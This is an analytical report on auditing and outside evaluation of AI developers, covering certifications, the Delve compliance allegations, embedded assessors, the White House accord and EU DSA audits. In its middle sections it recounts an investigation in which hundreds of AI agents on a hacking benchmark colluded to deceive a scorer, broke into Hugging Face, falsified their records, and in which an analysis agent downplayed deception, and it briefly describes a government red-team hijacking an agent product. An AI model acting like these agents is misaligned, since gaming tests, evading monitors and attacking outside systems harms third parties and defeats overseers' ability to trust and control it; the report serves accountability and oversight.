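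The breach should still matter to an auditor, because agents escaping from a test may mean that the company's risk assessment missed an obvious danger or that nobody was monitoring the test. Certification bodies can suspend a certificate when a management system has seriously failed. Neither OpenAI nor its certification body appears to have published an assessment of whether OpenAI's system did. The SOC 2 report that OpenAI released in the summer does not cover the breach, because its reporting period ended on June 30.

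Anthropic's experience is also a reason to be cautious about what a certificate proves. The company described its ISO 42001 certification as "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework that included rigorous testing and monitoring to verify that its systems behave as intended. Yet the eleven-month gap in its classifiers probably overlapped with the certificate's term, and nothing suggests that a surveillance audit caught it. Auditors who sample a few processes across a large company could easily miss one faulty classifier, but customers may reasonably have taken Anthropic's description to mean that someone had checked the classifiers.

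An ISO certificate shows that a company's management system met the standard's requirements when auditors sampled it, but it does not give an accountant's conclusion about the company's performance. When EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued a Google Cloud certificate under the older quality management standard ISO 9001, partway through the certificate's three-year term, it cited the limits of sampling and added that the certificate was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". It referred readers to a separate annual report by Ernst & Young LLP, prepared under American attestation standards.

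An ISO 42001 certificate also doesn't show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, European standards bodies published a separate standard on quality controls for providers of high-risk AI systems. CEPA explains that once the European Commission formally recognises this standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law. ISO 42001 overlaps with the new standard but cannot replace it.

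### The quality of the audits

Outsiders usually know little about how thorough an audit was. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the second yearly ISO 42001 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no nonconformities and no areas for improvement. That could mean the system is unusually well run or that the audit was undemanding. Microsoft makes the audit report available with the certificate, so readers can at least look for signs of either.

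The most serious recent allegations about this market concern Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous group of dissatisfied customers, accused the company of selling fake compliance. The American Bazaar quotes the group's claims that Delve fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions that audit firms approved without proper checks. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also alleged that reports contained conclusions written before the observation period had ended. Some reportedly marked controls as effective although evidence about access reviews, logging or incident response was missing.

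Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what its critics call pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company also attributes similarities between clients' reports to standard templates.

According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. Templates could explain much of the repeated wording, since a firm that examines many small software companies may well describe their controls in the same language. The allegation that an auditor signed a conclusion before the period was over would be much more damaging if true, because templates would not explain it and a Type II opinion signed early cannot rest on evidence from the whole period.

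The allegations remain unproven. IANS Research qualifies its description of the consequences with "if accurate". In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver takes the allegations seriously because they are specific, but says he has not verified them. WeMoral mentions a class action, but no court appears to have ruled on the claims. The clients Inc. names are start-ups such as Wispr Flow and 11x, not the large developers in the table above, so the case gives no direct reason to doubt those developers' reports.

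It does expose a weakness that any buyer of AI services could face. If the same company prepares the evidence and drafts the auditor's conclusion, the client is close to auditing itself, whichever firm signs the report. A buyer who reads the full SOC 2 report can check whether the tests match the supplier's actual systems and whether the accounting firm is licensed. For an accredited ISO certificate, the buyer can often confirm the issuer and scope in IAF CertSearch, a public database that Google Cloud refers its customers to. These checks would not reliably expose a competent forgery, and a buyer who sees only a badge can verify even less.

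## Outside evaluators: model tests, the Hugging Face investigation and embedded assessors

Specialist evaluators study what a company's models can do and why one of them misbehaved. Accountants and certification bodies usually examine only the company's procedures. Some evaluators belong to governments, and others are nonprofits or small companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models.

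### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, who are AI developers, use outside evaluators. For *confirmation*, an evaluator may repeat some of the developer's own tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. The evaluator may instead review the method, for example by asking whether a biology test detects the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge. A method review cannot reveal mistakes staff made while running the test. In a "holistic review", the evaluator follows the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports.

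Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it until it crossed a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI commissioned METR to review the methods used in those experiments. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's guidelines kept the review's scope narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account.

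To assess *robustness*, evaluators test the developer's safety claims with their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. In July 2025, specialists from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. They found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but by combining them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, they could take over the session about half the time. Someone who only read OpenAI's security documents would probably have missed this, because the product's designers had not foreseen the interaction that made it possible.

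For *supplementation*, developers most often borrow expertise in a field such as biosecurity.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near one might also need robustness testing. But a developer normally uses its own tests to estimate how close a model is to a threshold. If those tests are poor, it may skip robustness testing for a model that needs it. The Forum also advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. This protects secrets, but it works only if someone knows in advance which information will matter.

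### A four-day test of Astra

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, but SecureBio said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that it received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The disclosure follows AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators that AVERI staff helped write. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

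A dangerous ability found by SecureBio in four days would have been as good a finding as one made in 20 days, but failing to find one in four days is much weaker evidence, because some abilities appear only after an evaluator spends time working out how to draw them out. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

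Some problems would remain even if evaluators had more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the settings tested.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks without step-by-step direction. Some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who were on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. METR and Redwood both published the report from this single investigation on August 26.

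In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the last question, on whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour.

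The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of individual agents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in | First analysis |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | To learn how OpenAI had built the datasets, and to run more experiments |
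| August 15–16 | A further set of 1,196, with some overlap, which OpenAI had found by searching for use of the agents' main message board | To fill the gaps |

OpenAI chose the first set of transcripts by looking for signs of intrusion, so agents that had joined in were more likely to be in it. An investigator with only that set could not have worked out what share of the agents took part. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that a word that kept appearing in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

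In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems but could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

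METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis. The investigators value that use at roughly $400,000. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000–600,000. An evaluator that had to pay for its own computing could not easily have done this investigation.

### What the investigators found

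OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

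The attack seems to have begun as an attempt to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the permitted method, and agents with an impossible task looked for other ways to pass. They quickly worked out the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had not used the permitted method, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

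Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also experimented with falsifying their own records. The investigators found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it small-scale and easy to spot.

The investigators' counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives. To check their coverage, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Their account of the agents' reasoning depends more on excerpts that other AI systems selected.

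### What they could not verify

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model was made by the company under investigation and was one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

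These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the act was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent about this, it suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents lied deliberately, but they are not confident that they would have detected it. They published these problems themselves, which makes it much easier to judge how far to trust their other findings.

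Other parts of the account rely on OpenAI's word. The company said that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this. OpenAI also said that nothing critical was missing from the period between June 26 and July 6. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. On that day, OpenAI moved to a new copy of the system that the agents were misusing, which erased the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI copied the later messages on July 20. By then, agents had gained control of the computers that held the messages and could have tampered with them, though the investigators think this unlikely.

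The largest gaps came from the agreed scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned remedies. Agents had already caused an outage at OpenAI on July 4. The company investigated, paused some of its tests, and approved a restart on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A compliance reviewer would ask whether OpenAI's framework allowed the restart, and an adequacy reviewer would ask whether the repairs were good enough. Wijk and colleagues addressed neither question because of the agreed scope. OpenAI published a separate report on the same day. The outside investigators did not see it in advance or check its claims, so their work does not support claims made only in that report.

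They also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that a full investigation cover both questions and estimated that it could take weeks or months. In November, ITPro reported that California was suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general had described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

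OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers who trust the investigators can conclude that the redactions did not hide a major finding.

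The investigators also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Such candour is unusual, but any evaluator that works by invitation probably faces the same pressure.

### Pledges and the White House accord

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company long before release. Apollo proposes embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. Apollo hoped to do such work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the July attack supports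 its point about timing. The agents were mostly copies of a model OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have covered that model.

Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators. In mid-September 2026, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would have employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, so an Accenture team that found a serious fault in Anthropic's models could damage a product that its colleagues help to sell. According to NPR, neither company addressed this conflict in its press release.

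Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on September 12 that his company would follow Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio reports that he, too, promised "employee-like access".

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of checks. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. In the second, an internal team determines whether those controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and makes sure the company deals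 with the problems.

Suppose Northfield has a system that alerts staff when one of its agents tries to reach an outside website. Under the accord, an internal team might check whether the alerts arrive. An outsider would check this too, perhaps by staging an attempt, and the board committee would ask what was done about any faults. The accord would not require the outsider to consider whether Northfield should have given its agents a route to the internet at all. "As intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so this part of the accord resembles a compliance review more than an adequacy review.

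The accord carries no penalties. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no audit method and no duty to publish. It does not say what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a superficial examination. The signatories did agree to keep meeting to develop standards, and the text suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

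### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dispute is relevant to outside evaluation because it concerns what employees may tell outsiders.

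OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company claims that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. It also denies dismissing them, or ever dismissing anyone, for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

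The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni says the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying an Associated Press report, Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason, although it was part of his job.

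OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly right if the rules were unclear. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also urge the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

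The researchers warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues more reluctant to speak. No one appears to have measured this, but it is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The August investigators relied on conversations with nine researchers whom they found forthcoming, and the next team may find people more guarded. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not.

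### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table's details come from that announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the assessors' statements.

| Assessor | Main question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly try to escape human control, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and copies saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
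| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | The internal workings of models, which Goodfire studies with its own software |
| METR | What misbehaviour arose in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and did the company miss any? | Saved copies of the model, records of its actions and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | Selected tests and results, a handful of models, transcripts and safety case documents |

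In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Apollo and Transluce are gathering evidence for confirmation and robustness. METR's work also goes beyond confirmation, because METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. Goodfire's work is mostly supplementation. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

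#### Access

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

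Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions", a standard quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement. That assessment would match the accord's third layer most closely, since it would examine whether the monitoring works.

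Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. Balesni says he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access even after Altman's promise. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. She may be right about the value of that access, but Altman promised something broader. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners but finds that the agreements do not fulfil the September pledge.

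He also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Clean reports from all four would therefore not show whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which is what a compliance review would check.

#### Publication

Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions.

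The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Northfield told an assessor that a monitoring system had been off for a week, and the assessor couldn't see that week's logs. If Northfield declined to confirm the engineer's account, a rule like this would let the assessor report that Northfield had declined and that this limited the assessor's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. Readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

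Transluce controls the text of its report and will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the kind that made up about 95% of the agents in the July attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, its public report would have to omit the finding, though OpenAI's overseers would receive the unredacted version.

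#### Reporting lines

Those overseers are the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. If that fails, it can raise the matter with the committee directly. This gives the committee a source of information that management does not control, which is an aim of the accord's fourth layer. Because only the committee's members will see everything, their response will matter more to the public than usual.

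OpenAI's protocols for the assessments also cover disclosures of conflicts of interest, and "cool off periods".

### Who funds the evaluators

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and workspace. METR similarly accepts free computing from AI companies but takes no money from them or their employees. It said in one report, which NPR quotes, that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

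Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers. It could not study unreleased models without their consent, and few nonprofits could afford many evaluations if each took $400,000 worth of computing. The Frontier Model Forum says the field needs clear economic models to reach the necessary depth and scale. A later section covers research on how payment affects auditors' judgement.

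According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it is independent, but a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. It has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A strict ban on such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work.

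### What continuing access adds to a dated review

A reviewer who visits once can discover a past failure if the records survive. Suppose one of Northfield's monitoring systems fails for 10 days at a random point in the year, and a reviewer is on site for 14 days. The chance that the two periods overlap is only about 6%. But if the system keeps complete logs, the reviewer can find the failure months later, and permanent access would mainly help them find it sooner.

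Continuing access is most valuable when the evidence will not last. In the July case, OpenAI erased the agents' earlier messages before the investigators arrived and had shut down the main model by the time they wanted to question it. OpenAI also told them that it could not reconstruct exactly when every action occurred with the time and computing power available. An assessor already inside the company could have asked it to preserve those messages and might have questioned the July 7 restart before the attack. OpenAI might not have listened, since none of its agreements gives an assessor the power to stop a test.

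Continuing access also lets an evaluator correct early mistakes. The Hugging Face investigators had only six days, but these were split across three visits, so they could identify missing data, ask for it and revise their findings. If they had needed to publish after the first visit, they would have based their account of the attack on a quarter of the transcripts they eventually received, and OpenAI had selected that quarter for signs of intrusion.

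OpenAI's pilots only partly offer these advantages. Apollo's four-month visit and Transluce's six-week visit are long but limited to agreed subjects. An assessor with good access to one training run may still notice nothing about another team's experiment. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model. Repeated visits might come close to continuing access if the scope grows each time.

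The longer evaluators work daily beside a company's engineers, the more they may come to share the engineers' assumptions about which risks are serious, and the harder they may find it to criticise people who have been helpful. Apollo's pilot builds on earlier joint research in which Apollo tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. That experience makes the team better at spotting weaknesses, but it could also make them more inclined to trust methods they know well. An evaluator with a close working relationship can still publish unwelcome conclusions, as METR did in its critical reviews of Anthropic's reports. However, outsiders cannot tell how often evaluators soften their findings, because a softened finding looks the same as one that was mild to begin with.

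Some of the November terms would help with this. Transluce's list of refused requests will show readers what OpenAI would not allow, and because Transluce can go directly to the board committee, it does not depend entirely on the staff it works with. Rotating the teams would also help, as would funding from someone other than the developer, which Brundage and colleagues require from their third assurance level upwards. But OpenAI could still decline to renew an agreement with an assessor it found too demanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

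## Audits already required by law: large online platforms and New York hiring tools

Two laws provide precedents for the compulsory outside checks Kokotajlo demands. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Legislators did not have frontier AI in mind when they wrote either law, but both have produced several years of results.

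### Who must have a DSA audit, and who may do it

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission decides which services qualify. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, the number of designated services reached 28 in August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts.

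OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties for very large services, such as assessing and reducing ChatGPT's risks to children, mental well-being and elections. The first audit period starts four months after designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. OpenAI's first report should therefore be ready by about the end of 2027. Because the audit concerns a public service, it would not cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one whose copies attacked Hugging Face.

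The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards. The auditor also may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for these audits, interprets "other services" broadly enough to include a one-off test of a content moderation system for the company's internal use, but not an ordinary financial audit. Under a similar rule for AI, a firm that had tested Northfield's models for a fee could not audit Northfield for the next 12 months.

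The company must give auditors all the data they need, including personal data, and let them use its systems and test environments, question its staff and visit its premises. It may not influence their choice of methods. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, have to negotiate for most of this.

### What the auditor must conclude

Every year, the auditor separately examines each DSA duty and any voluntary commitments the company has made under EU codes of conduct. For each duty or commitment, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance. The conclusion is "positive" if the company complied and "negative" if it did not. "Positive with comments" means that the company complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the company used.

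The overall opinion depends on the worst conclusion. A platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same negative opinion as a platform that fails all 80, so the conclusions on individual duties are far more informative.

Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to write an audit implementation report, which describes what it will do or explains why it rejects a recommendation and what it will do instead. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the company must publish the audit within three months of completion. It must also make public its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The Commission can use the audit as evidence, but makes its own findings before imposing a fine.

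### The published results

*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, counts the results of the first two rounds. It gives the overall opinions for 2024 as percentages, which correspond to the whole numbers below.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
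| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive audit opinion in 2025, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points. Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025.

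KPMG describes the trend as a steady improvement. Negative conclusions about manipulative design, for example, fell from roughly 26% of platforms to 5%. But some results became worse. No platform received a negative conclusion in 2024 on giving priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", the expert bodies that report illegal content, but 23% did a year later. KPMG is also one of the main DSA auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work. The percentages for single duties appear to leave out cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion, and four platforms were new in 2025.

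Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each conclusion to every duty in the article. One failure could therefore count several times, so Wikipedia may not have been the least compliant platform.

Companies were still publishing the third round at the start of December 2026, and no full count of its opinions has appeared. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, despite a year of public criticism. Pornhub argued that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, the consulting firm FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub noncompliant on the protection of minors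 for the second year in a row.

### Undefined benchmarks

Auditors found many more breaches of precise duties than of vague ones. The following figures from KPMG cover the 2025 round.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the service's systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
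| Keep the documents that support the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

An auditor can check the last duty by sampling reports and seeing whether each person received a reply, when it arrived and whether it explained how to appeal. The first two duties have no comparable test. The large number of comments suggests that this difference helps explain the audit results, and KPMG attributes the comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the risk duties. Platforms may instead have taken risk assessment more seriously than replying to users.

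For these duties, the delegated regulation requires auditors to consider whether a platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are effective, which resembles an adequacy review. But under the same regulation, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who finds that a platform met its benchmarks, but has remarks about the benchmarks, should normally conclude "positive with comments".

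Suppose a video platform decides that its measures for protecting teenagers are effective if 90% of the teenagers it surveys say they feel safe. The auditor can confirm that the survey took place and that 91% gave this answer. Even if the auditor thinks feeling safe is a poor measure of actual harm, the auditor will still give a positive conclusion, with that objection as a comment. An audit of Northfield's safety framework would have the same problem, because Northfield would have written the standard the auditor used.

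First-round auditors mostly checked procedures. Albert (2025) read all 19 reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors looked at whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a mitigation measure. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of the audits, and Albert thinks they brought the habits of financial auditing with them.

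Platforms must assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks, but the law doesn't define a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do such an assessment. As Albert points out, none said that a particular launch should have triggered one, because that would have required the auditor to decide what "critical" means. AI developers face a similar problem if their safety frameworks promise new tests after a "significant" change to a model without defining significance.

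Auditors can also interpret the same duty differently. *DSA Audits*, by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, compares audits of how eight platforms let influencers declare that a post is an advertisement. The auditors found all eight compliant, though they apparently differed in how they understood the duty and how rigorously they checked it. Readers therefore can't tell from the auditors' conclusions which platform does it best.

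A regulator can narrow the problem by publishing its own benchmarks, which give auditors a standard that their clients did not write. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them. A cautious auditor probably won't reach a negative conclusion without such a standard, but a determined one sometimes can. FTI reached one in its first audit of Pornhub without much help from the guidelines.

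### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their risk duties, because the Commission was already investigating those companies. The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Under that guidance, auditors should often not give a conclusion during an investigation, since the Commission may hold important evidence that they haven't seen.

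The DSA lets auditors leave a point open if they explain why they could not audit it. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that an investigation is a good enough reason, and suspects that the auditors' real worry is liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The official reason seems weak, because an auditor with full access to a company can form a view on the evidence it has, and evidence may exist elsewhere in any audit. Leaving points open for this reason also means that auditors give no opinion in the cases where the regulator already suspects a serious breach.

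In 2024, FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, while the Commission was investigating the company, and gave the only negative conclusions of that round on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the points under investigation. AliExpress was the only other company of the original 19 to change auditors. The DSA allows such changes, and some audit laws require them periodically to protect independence. But a company can easily avoid a second bad result if it can replace a critical auditor with one whose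 industry guidance favours giving no conclusion.

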